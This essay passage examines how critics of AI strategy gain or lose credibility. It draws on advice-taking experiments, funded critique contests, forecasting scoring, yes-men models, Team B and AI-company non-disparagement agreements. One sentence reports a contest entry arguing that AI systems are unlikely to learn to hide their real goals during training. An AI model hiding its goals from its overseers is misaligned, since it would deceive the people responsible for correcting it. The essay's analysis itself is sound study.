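Later experiments suggest that people can sometimes recognize good advisers without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Four computer-generated advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time. All four sounded sure equally often, but two were well calibrated, meaning that they were more likely to be right when they sounded sure. Half of the participants got feedback on each answer, but both groups were influenced more by the accurate advisers and by the well-calibrated ones. The participants without feedback also tended to rate these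 advisers as more trustworthy, but this effect was not reliable.

The dot-counters could do this because accurate advisers agreed with them more often. If a listener is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The dot-counters were right about 71% of the time, so they agreed with the better advisers on about 63% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. They could learn more by giving extra weight to agreement when they felt sure of their own answer.

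This method needs conditions that are rare in AI strategy. Participants heard from each adviser 100 times and knew something about the answer themselves. A listener who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, however good the adviser is. The listener's errors also have to be independent of the adviser's. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust became distorted when participants and advisers tended to make the same mistakes, because agreement then makes an adviser seem more reliable than she is. People who follow AI strategy often read the same essays as the critics they are judging, so their agreement with a critic is weaker evidence of the critic's accuracy than it feels.

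In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose their advisers in nine experiments with 360 participants. When people judged the dates of historical events without feedback, they showed no preference for the more accurate adviser, though they had answered only 15 questions with each. But when the advisers differed mainly in how often they agreed with the participant, people chose the more agreeable one 63% of the time. Given a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, people split about evenly without feedback but chose the accurate one 83% of the time with it.

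Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. AI strategy is very uncertain and attracts many reflective people, so a critic who claims certainty could lose standing with some readers.

### From photographs to AI strategy

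The weight-guessing experiments leave out most of what a strategy critic does. Their advisers gave an interval and a percentage in writing, with no reasons. A critic who thinks a pause would fail can explain how a state might hide a data centre, and readers can check that explanation for errors. They may also know who employs her and what other critics think. This other information might make readers rely less on confidence than the participants did. The gap between 95% and 30% was also unusually wide, and over 90% of the participants were students.

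Other differences could make confidence matter more. Most people have some idea of what a 200-pound person looks like, but hardly anyone has experience of an international pause on AI training. Readers also can't trade a lottery ticket for the correct answer, as participants in the study could. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to benefit political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional and too distant to assess. Critiques of AI plans tend to have the same features.

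The size of the effect is probably different in AI strategy, but its direction probably carries over, since it depends on listeners being unable to check the claims and having some reason to think that confident speakers know more. A fair test would have to give officials confident and cautious versions of the same critique of a plan and measure which one changed their decisions.

### Contests that paid for changed minds

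In 2022 and 2023, three contests offered money for critiques of beliefs and priorities, including those about AI. Most of the claims involved would take decades to resolve, and the organisers mainly rewarded entries that changed the judges' minds. Sah and colleagues measured something similar, but in these contests persuading someone earned money.

*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Teperowski Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Judges were to reward work according to how much it changed their minds about something important. Becoming more confident in an existing view counted, and someone who checked a piece of work and found that it held up could also win. The ten judges included staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism and of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The rules asked judges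 with a conflict of interest to step aside.

The contest's organisers argued that a company that never makes a profit eventually fails, whereas a charity can keep raising money without achieving much. Useful criticism can also be thankless, since checking someone else's facts brings little glory. The organisers wrote that the movement has a responsibility to try to create feedback loops where none exist naturally. The contest did create one, but critics learned only what readers thought of their work, not whether they were right.

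The contest drew 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes, $20,000, for reviewing an influential forecast of when AI would match human abilities. The judges praised her for being straightforward about her uncertainties and faulted another winner for arguing too strongly from rough numbers. So they may have been less impressed by confidence than the students in the laboratory were. But these are only the judges' stated reasons, and in the weight-guessing experiments people's ratings were more cautious than their behaviour.

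One $1,000 prize went to critics who argued that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had overestimated how long the benefits of deworming programmes last. GiveWell soon agreed that a correction would lower its estimate, and reckoned that making it sooner would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. The critics could work from a published calculation, which AI plans seldom provide. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* welcomed the prize money but asked what the contest announcement implied would not be rewarded. It also won $1,000, even though many of the judges disagreed with his claims.

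The second contest, the AI Worldview Prize, went further and published how much it would pay for changing specific probability estimates. Nick Beckstead announced it in September 2022 for the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that could cheaply replace people at any job) arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It made similar offers for his estimate of a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043.

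These thresholds made it easier to win with a reassuring argument than with an alarming one, though both paid $1.5 million. To go from 15% to 75%, a consistent reasoner needs evidence about 17 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To go from 15% to 3%, the reasoner needs evidence only about six times as likely to appear if the catastrophe isn't coming as if it is.

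Beckstead argued for paying this way because these beliefs would steer hundreds of millions of dollars, and finding a mistake early could save the money and years of work. Large prizes would also test a common suspicion that experts could easily refute worries about advanced AI but couldn't be bothered to. He expected entrants to doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area would admit a mistake, so superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment would read some of the entries and could recommend extra prizes. He acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-range questions, but he wanted them as a calibrated and impartial jury. They too would judge entries by whether the arguments persuaded them.

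The adviser in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model does best by confirming what her audience already thinks. The largest prizes here rewarded disagreement instead, because an entrant who thought 15% was about right could not win them. Beckstead accepted that the prize might encourage people to hold different views from his, but he thought this was hard to avoid when the aim was to find information that would change the fund's decisions. He pointed out that people who agreed with him could still win $200,000 for the best reference work on a question.

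A commenter on the announcement pointed out that someone with evidence on both sides had a reason to present only the evidence that would push the fund over a threshold. The commenter suggested paying in proportion to each shift in belief, so that evidence in either direction would earn something. Another replied that small shifts are worth disproportionately little. If a funder who is split evenly between two scenarios moves to 51%, she redirects 1% of her spending and makes that money about 1% more useful. Under simple assumptions, a shift ten times as large is worth about a hundred times as much. That supports paying mainly for large changes, but people would still have a reason to leave out evidence on the other side.

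FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed. Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2022), now called Coefficient Giving, then promised its own contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. The rules in Open Philanthropy (2023) gave 67% of the weight to changing a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and 33% to clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs. An entry could also help by identifying a crux, a question whose answer would change the views of people who disagree. The judges were employees, and the organisers kept their names secret so that entrants could not tailor their work to one judge's opinions. The judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

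The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel of judges, arguing that like-minded groups tend to confirm what they already believe. An organiser shared the worry about groupthink but replied that the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which outside judges would find harder to represent. That is a reasonable way to learn what persuades a funder, but it doesn't correct the funder's blind spots. The organiser admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview.

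According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, six of the 135 entries shared $225,000, and a separate $75,000 went to a forecasting project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely to learn by default to hide their real goals during training. In some cases, the judges liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected. An organiser later explained that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much. The contest had looked for the best challenges to those views, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges.

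None of the three announcements included a plan to compare entries with later events. The judges of the effective altruism contest came closest to a follow-up when they encouraged the author of one private critique to report within 12 months on how the organisation he criticised had responded. His report would show whether the critique had an effect, but not whether it was right. Anyone can check in 2043 whether AGI has arrived, but the rules included no extra money for entrants who turned out to be right and no requirement that those who were persuasive but wrong return any.

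## Do critics gain status by being negative or contrarian?

Few critics of AI plans will win prize money, but many can hope to gain a reputation for being clever. Experiments suggest that harsh critics seem more intelligent than kind ones, and audiences tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. A critic can therefore gain standing without being right very often. However, people who disagree with their own group may get little credit for it.

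### Harsh critics seem clever

For "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile took two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. According to a Clive Thompson article quoted in The Dish (2014), she asked 55 students to judge the reviewer's intelligence, and they thought the negative reviewer was much smarter, but also crueller and less warm. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in *New Year's Eve Self-Knowledge Blogging* (2007), negative reviewers seemed more competent and expert even when the positive review was independently rated better and more forceful.

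The experiment was small, and it seems to have no well-known independent replication. Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, wrote in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020) that researchers had paid this work comparatively little attention. He argues that the effect creates a "cruelty incentive" for insecure people to attack ideas whether or not the ideas are good, because tearing down someone else's idea probably takes much less effort than developing one's own.

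People also behave as if harshness will impress others. In two earlier experiments, Amabile and Glazebrook (1982) found that people judged others' work more negatively when they felt insecure about their intellect or expected a higher-status audience. The psychologists Bryan Gibson and Debra Oberlander call this use of criticism to look smart "hypercriticism". A critic who testifies about an AI treaty before ministers or famous scientists might be harsher for the same reason.

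A critic's harshness could also be sincere. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five experiments in which undergraduates talked briefly by webcam with someone who secretly worked for the researchers. Students who were trying to seem smart, for example, came away thinking the other person was less smart. A critic who wants to look clever may likewise come to believe that the planner is less clever.

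Berg's own research suggests that harsh judges are not especially accurate. He asked circus managers and creators to predict how much audiences would like new acts, then showed the acts to a large audience sample. Managers liked the acts less than creators did. They were also worse than creators at predicting how well other people's acts would do, and no better than laypeople. But creators overrated their own acts, which is a good reason for planners to want outside critics. A circus manager who is too generous also risks much less than a government that adopts a bad AI plan.

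### The belief that cynics are clever

"Rival states will not honour a pause" is a negative claim about a plan, but it can also be a cynical claim about people. Psychologists use "cynicism" for the belief that self-interest drives nearly everything people do. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, described a cynic and an idealist to 195 people recruited online and asked which of the two would do better at various tasks. On average, participants chose the cynic for 70% of the tasks that needed mental ability, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6% of those that needed social skill, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

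The word "idealist" may have sounded naive. When Stavrova and Ehlebracht instead described that person's views as "positive" and dropped the social tasks, 190 new participants chose the cynic only 56% of the time, and the effect fell from 0.76 to 0.20 standard deviations. It was somewhat larger than 0.20 among 137 German students, who chose the cynic 62% of the time. So the belief seems to be real, but its strength depends a good deal on whom the cynic is compared with.

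The belief also seems to be wrong. Among 9,197 German adults, more cynical people did worse on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and science, with a correlation of −0.25. Across 30 countries, more competent people tended to be cynical only where corruption and weak rule of law justified it, while less competent people were cynical everywhere. These correlations are too weak to judge any one critic by. But they suggest that distrust alone is not a sign of insight, so a reader should ask what evidence the critic has about these particular governments.

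Critics on opposite sides of the AI debate can both benefit from sounding cynical. One who thinks AI plans are too complacent may say that companies will cut corners on safety to make money. Another who thinks AI is overhyped may say that companies exaggerate its powers for the same reason. Either may be right, but both are likely to sound a little cleverer for pointing to self-interest. Seeming clever may not bring them authority, though. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren (2024), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that cynics seldom become leaders. People may also become cynical because others passed them over, according to The Psychologist.

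### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

In *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the reputations of Nostradamus and Francis Fukuyama. Nostradamus wrote 942 vague, undated verses, and his admirers can match one to almost any event. Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy was the final form of government. Alexander would give that prediction a C−, but commentators declare Fukuyama refuted whenever something dramatic happens. News reports cover events that occur, not quiet years.

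Alexander expected this to hurt people who say that AI is overhyped. His example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting bold claims about AI. Suppose that people predict 50 enormous advances over ten years and only one arrives. Marcus would have been right 49 times, but everyone would be talking about the one advance and quoting his doubts back at him. (AI has advanced much faster since then than Alexander supposed in this example, so it illustrates how audiences judge sceptics and doesn't vindicate them.)

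The pseudonymous writer lc, in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, finds the same bias in computer security. Nobody notices the company that doesn't suffer an attack. If an expert correctly dismisses a threat, people later think her conclusion was obvious. If she warns of a threat that never appears, they forget the warning within a few years. Her best strategy is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for whatever does.

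Suppose a critic names 20 ways an AI plan could go wrong, and three of them happen. If she gave each a 90% probability, her Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 17 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.69. The table compares this with the scores for three other probabilities.

| Probability given to each failure | Brier score (lower is better) | Hits to claim in public |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.69 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 15% | 0.13 | 3 |
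| 0% | 0.15 | 0 |

All three critics who warned of the failures can claim the same three hits, although their scores are very different. The last row could describe a planner who insisted that none of the 20 failures would happen. He scores far better than the critic who said 90%, but she can publicly point to three failures that she predicted and he ruled out. If she isn't penalized for misses, she also has a reason to make her list longer. Adding 20 more failures with a 15% chance each would give her three more hits on average.

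Even the critic who said 15% hasn't shown that she knew which failures would occur. Someone who gave 70% to each of the three that happened and 5% to each of the rest would have scored about 0.02.

Long lists can still be useful. If each of the 20 failures has a 15% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. If any one of them would ruin the plan, the plan is bad, and the planner who gave them all 0% made a serious mistake, whatever his Brier score. lc similarly thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, probably meant most of the items as requirements for success and wasn't trying to accumulate correct predictions. But lc expects readers to give him credit for the correct ones anyway when they look back around 2028.

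Critics who say AI is overhyped can use the same method. Many technology products disappoint, so a critic who lists 20 that will flop will probably have some hits to quote. A critic who warns that a complacent plan will end in disaster by a certain year is easy to mock if the year passes without one. The bias helps whoever predicts newsworthy events, and either side can word its claims as predictions of such events.

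### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

Some contrarians stake their reputation on one dramatic forecast rather than many. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that getting such a forecast right can be a sign of poor judgment. Because extreme events are rare, people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, so people who overreact to a few signs and predict them often will correctly predict more of them.

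Suppose that 90 of 100 forecasters are careful and, because the signs are usually weak, foresee only 5% of crashes. The other ten are reckless and predict a crash every other year regardless of the evidence. When a crash comes, on average 4.5 careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted it. More than half of those who were right are reckless, although only a tenth of all forecasters are.

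Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few who foresaw a rise in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

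A hostile reviewer on the blog Daily Speculations complains that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure partly guarantees the result. The second objection has some merit, since anyone who often strays far from the consensus will tend to have large errors. But for the same reason, a few correct extreme forecasts are poor evidence of skill. A better reason for caution is that Denrell and Fang assume a careful reading of the evidence leads to moderate forecasts. If most experts underestimate AI progress for years, people with extreme forecasts could be right repeatedly, and for good reasons.

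Audiences make the problem worse by checking forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large overall (6.96 against 0.67), but it was smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

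Forecasters who reassure people, by contrast, can be punished when they are wrong. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, but any expert watching would have learned that it is safer to warn than to reassure.

Lerch and colleagues show that the bias disappears if people sort cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For a critic of AI plans, that means collecting everything she called likely and counting how often it occurred. A critic who predicted every year that AI progress would stall, or that an AI disaster was close, would look prescient in the year she was right, but her full track record would look much less impressive.

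### Status only after a demonstration

Computer security has an informal rule against giving critics status for warnings alone. The rule is "POC || GTFO", a rude way of saying "show a proof of concept or leave". As lc explains, someone who argues that a product has a flaw gets no credit, however good the argument, until she demonstrates the failure, ideally in a product that people use but at least in a toy program.

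The standard exists partly because attacks that sound convincing often don't work. lc says that inexperienced hackers are often shocked at how many of their attacks "almost" work, because they forget that the defenders have been thinking too. Critics of an AI plan can similarly overlook that the planner has already prepared for their objection, and sceptics who argue that some method of building AI must soon reach its limit can overlook that engineers are looking for ways around it.

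Demonstrations also lead to better defences. lc imagines a party guest who warns a programmer in the 1980s that attackers could corrupt his program's memory. They guess how an attack would work and agree on a fix, but the guess is wrong and the fix fails. In a second version, the programmer asks for a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with an attack that works. They can then design a defence against that attack. Attackers eventually get around this defence too, and lc admits the system is imperfect.

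One objection is that nobody can demonstrate the failure of a system that does not exist yet. A reader who later reviewed the post added that he wouldn't want a proof of concept for a superintelligence with bad goals. He suggested a softer rule, that critics either demonstrate a problem or admit they are unsure. Researchers can also test a predicted failure on a small model and then in more realistic conditions, and give the prediction less credit if the failure fades as conditions become more realistic.

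Even under the softer rule, much of a strategy critique has to rest on argument. A critic could demonstrate that a data centre can be hidden from inspectors, but not that a government would choose to hide one. People who say AI is overhyped can also meet the demonstration standard more easily, at least at first. They can make a current model fail in minutes, while someone worried about later models has nothing to show. But a failure today is weak evidence about models two years from now, so a sceptic who predicts the failure will persist should give reasons or admit to being unsure.

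### The costs and benefits of dissent

People who dissent inside a group often find it harder to gain status than the evidence so far suggests. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has spent much of her career studying dissenters, warns that they take a risk and that people won't think better of them for it. In the same interview, excerpted in The Waiter's Pad's *Charlan Nemeth* (2018), she says that a dissenter has to be consistent over time to have any effect.

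These findings are compatible with Amabile's because her students read attacks on someone else's book, whereas Nemeth's dissenters contradict the people who are judging them. An outside critic who mocks a company's AI plan for readers who already distrust the company is like the reviewer in Amabile's study. An employee who raises the same objection in a planning meeting is like Nemeth's dissenters, as is a safety researcher who tells enthusiastic colleagues that their plan is reckless or tells worried colleagues that their fears are exaggerated.

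Dissent helps groups even when the dissenter gains nothing. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one challenger, even a mistaken one, frees other people to think for themselves. A critic could therefore be wrong about every failure she names and still prompt a planner to notice one she missed.

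The dissent probably has to be sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each believed she was exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written the arguments in advance. In some groups one person disagreed with the majority, either because he held that view or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same either way.

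In one study, participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) later compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion either matched the assigned role, contradicted it or was unknown. Participants produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three.

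A critic who seems to disagree for the sake of her reputation or to win a prize may have a similar problem, because listeners who think she is playing a part have less reason to reconsider their own views. A company that wants to find the weaknesses in its AI plan would therefore probably learn more from an employee who really thinks the plan will fail than from one assigned to argue against it.

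## When does loyalty shape what critics and planners say?

An employee who thinks her company's plan will fail has to decide whether to tell the people who set her pay. Economists have described two ways that depending on them can distort her advice, even if nobody dictates what she writes. She may shift her findings towards what her boss believes, or avoid a true conclusion because it would make her look like she belongs to the wrong camp. Critics outside the company can have similar loyalties to a cause, a movement or a funder.

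### When the boss's opinion is the only yardstick

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) describes the first distortion, which arises in firms that judge their workers subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the steps. A boss has a rough estimate of some number he needs to know. A worker can study the question, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only compare her estimate with his, so he pays her more when the two are close. This is a reasonable way to reward effort, because both estimates tend to be near the truth, so a careful worker's estimate will usually be closer to his. But she can also bring her estimate closer to his by finding out what he thinks.

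Suppose a director at an AI company asks an analyst how many years an international pause on AI training would last. Her evidence points to eight years, with a typical error of one year. The director's own opinion has a typical error of about 1.4 years. A colleague hints to her that the director thinks four years, and such hints are typically off by a year. If her bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between her report and the director's opinion, she does best to report her best guess of that opinion:

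report = ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5 years

The weight on the hint is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1), where 1, 2 and 1 are the squared errors of her evidence, his opinion and the hint. (This assumes that neither of them knows anything else about the question.)

If the hint was right and the director takes her report at face value, he will average it with his own estimate of four years, giving hers twice the weight because her evidence is better. He settles on 4.7 years, whereas an honest report would have led him to 6.7. If he suspects shading, he can try to correct for it, but he doesn't know exactly what hint she heard, and if his guess about the hint is off by one year, his estimate of her evidence will be off by three. If she had known his opinion exactly, she would have repeated it, and he could not have worked out her evidence from her report at all.

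A flat salary would remove a critic's reason to slant her report, but also her reason to work hard on it. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a firm can get both effort and honesty with a well-designed contract. Their result matters less where the rewards are promotions, invitations or the next grant, since people usually award these at their own discretion.

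Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses don't behave like the one in the model, who should hide his opinion until his analysts have reported and stop them from comparing notes. Bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. One suggested explanation is that their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The heads of AI companies publish long essays on how they expect AI to develop and what should be done about it, so their staff know their views. Many of those staff may have joined because they already agreed. Whether staff agree sincerely or to please their bosses, an outsider learns little about a plan from hearing that the people who work on it think it is sound. The model doesn't fit every workplace, however. One commenter had mostly worked in places where it was fashionable to disagree with management, perhaps because engineers like to look smarter than their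 managers.

### When the truth would make an adviser look biased

The second distortion can affect an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist advising a policy maker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad so that he will listen to her later.

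The same thing could happen with a pause on AI training. Suppose an official thinks a pause is equally likely to hold or fail, and asks a researcher whose evidence is right 75% of the time. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she only wants a good decision, and a 20% chance that she is an ally of the industry who would say the pause will fail whatever her evidence shows. Everyone later finds out what happened.

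| Her report | What happens | Official's belief that she is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| The pause will hold | Either | 100% |
| The pause will fail | It fails | 75% |
| The pause will fail | It holds | 50% |

If a researcher correctly predicts that the pause will fail, her reputation for honesty still falls from 80% to 75%. Industry allies predict every failure, while an honest researcher predicts only three in four, so a correct prediction of failure is slightly more typical of an ally. If allies sometimes said the pause would hold in order to look impartial, the differences would be smaller, but predicting failure would still lower her reputation.

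The researcher in this example would still tell the truth unless later decisions mattered about 34 times as much to her as this one. Morris points out that the distortion is greatest when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when it does the least harm. But Morris's adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants people to listen to her in the future. A researcher who could also lose her job or her friends has more reason to distort her advice, and might do so on important questions too.

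If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, the shading becomes self-defeating and their reports carry no information, as in the earlier example without feedback. Feedback doesn't remove the problem here, because the official always learns what happened but uses it to judge the adviser's motives as well as her evidence. Paying for accuracy could again restore honesty. Honesty is also easier to sustain if the adviser can later prove what evidence she had, so it matters whether a critic can publish her evidence or only her verdict.

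The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. In AI, the official might suspect one researcher of working for the industry and another of wanting to stop AI at any cost. If both suspicions are equally strong, honest yes-or-no answers are possible again, but advisers who can give finer answers tend to give ones near the middle. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take unwelcome positions to improve their reputations, so a harsh verdict does not prove that an adviser is independent.

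### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three outside teams read the same secret evidence as the US intelligence agencies and write competing assessments of the Soviet Union. A board of presidential advisers thought the agencies' estimates were complacent, partly because they had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. Two of the teams studied air defence and missile accuracy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, which studied Soviet aims and is usually what people mean by "Team B". Its members and advisers included the retired general Daniel Graham, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a young official, Paul Wolfowitz.

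The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked people who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, so nobody had to press them to reach a pessimistic conclusion. Pipes later argued that a second team that thought like the first would have tested nothing, and the experiments with sincere dissenters and devil's advocates give his argument some support. But the team's disagreement with the agencies was only about as informative as an industry ally's prediction that a pause will fail, so readers had to judge the team's arguments. A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 accepted some of the team's criticisms, but thought the exercise was less useful than it might have been because the members represented only one segment of opinion.

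Team B argued that CIA analysts spent too much effort counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The team believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that they might expect to gain enough military advantage within ten years to pursue their aims much more aggressively.

Team B's treatment of missing evidence has become notorious. The Soviet navy had worked extensively on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, but US intelligence had not identified a deployed system. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some. The failure to find a system, however, was not evidence that one existed. If an analyst starts with a 30% belief that such a system exists, and thinks US intelligence would have had a 40% chance of spotting it, then after a search finds nothing,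 her belief should fall to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7), or about 20%. If the system were very well hidden, the failed search would barely lower her belief, but it still couldn't raise it. The size of the research effort was a good reason to start with a higher number, and the guess wasn't absurd, since Soviet submarines did later carry sensors for detecting another submarine's wake.

Some of Team B's claims about weapons were specific enough to score. It expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms-control official who wrote *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), gives the real figure as 235. The separate team on missile accuracy thought Soviet missiles might be more accurate than the official estimates allowed, but in 1985 the CIA lowered its accuracy estimate for the SS-19, one of the most important missiles.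 A 1989 CIA review of the agency's own forecasts found that it had repeatedly overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. So the estimates of modernisation that Team B thought were too low had mostly been too high. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded after the records became public that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong.

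Pipes disagreed. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986) and later interviews, he said that the team's real subject was Soviet nuclear strategy, and that it had correctly judged this strategy to be different from the American one. He pointed to documents from Polish archives which showed that Soviet planners intended to use nuclear weapons in a European war. These are good evidence that Soviet commanders didn't see such weapons purely as a deterrent, but they don't settle whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. In interviews for a Pentagon-funded study after the Cold War, former Soviet officials described leaders who feared such a war, and the researchers concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. Pipes was probably right that the CIA had paid too little attention to Soviet military thinking. But his defence relies on the claims that were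 hardest to check, and the team's report also made claims about bombers, which were easier to check.

Being wrong about the bombers doesn't seem to have hurt anyone's career. Several members helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby group for higher defence spending that included Ronald Reagan. After Reagan became president in 1981, Pipes joined the National Security Council staff, Nitze led arms negotiations and Wolfowitz headed policy planning at the State Department. Pipes had already returned to Harvard by 1984, when the Backfire forecast came due. These appointments show that someone can do well by belonging to the side that wins an election, before anyone checks the forecasts. They aren't evidence that Reagan rewarded exaggeration, since he probably chose these men because they were capable and shared his outlook.

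Pipes kept defending the team's conclusions for decades, and nothing suggests that its members privately doubted them. The way the organisers chose the members and the members' later campaigning clearly show their loyalty to a cause. The claim that it distorted their reading of the evidence is an inference, though the bomber forecast and the missing submarine detector give it some support.

### Silence as a condition of keeping shares

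In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to give up shares that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

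Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. Within days OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. That July, OpenAI's rival Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

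Secrecy made the terms more misleading. Suppose half the people who leave a company have serious criticisms of it, and that an agreement would cut the share of these critics who speak publicly from 60% to 10%. If outsiders know that leavers are free to talk, they should estimate a 29% chance that a silent leaver is a critic. With the agreement, the true figure is 47%. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will still assume 29%, and will take the silence as a sign that most leavers are content.

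The contract shows that OpenAI pressured people, but not how much the pressure changed what they said. Some who signed it may have had nothing bad to say, and others might have kept quiet anyway to protect friendships or future jobs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter asking companies to stop using such agreements to suppress concerns about risk. Six of them signed anonymously, so some people still had reasons to be cautious after the contract terms ended.

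### The terms for outside evaluators

Companies now invite critics in as well. Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development, and calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees. That access gives evaluators much better evidence, but they need the company's permission to get access and to publish what they find.

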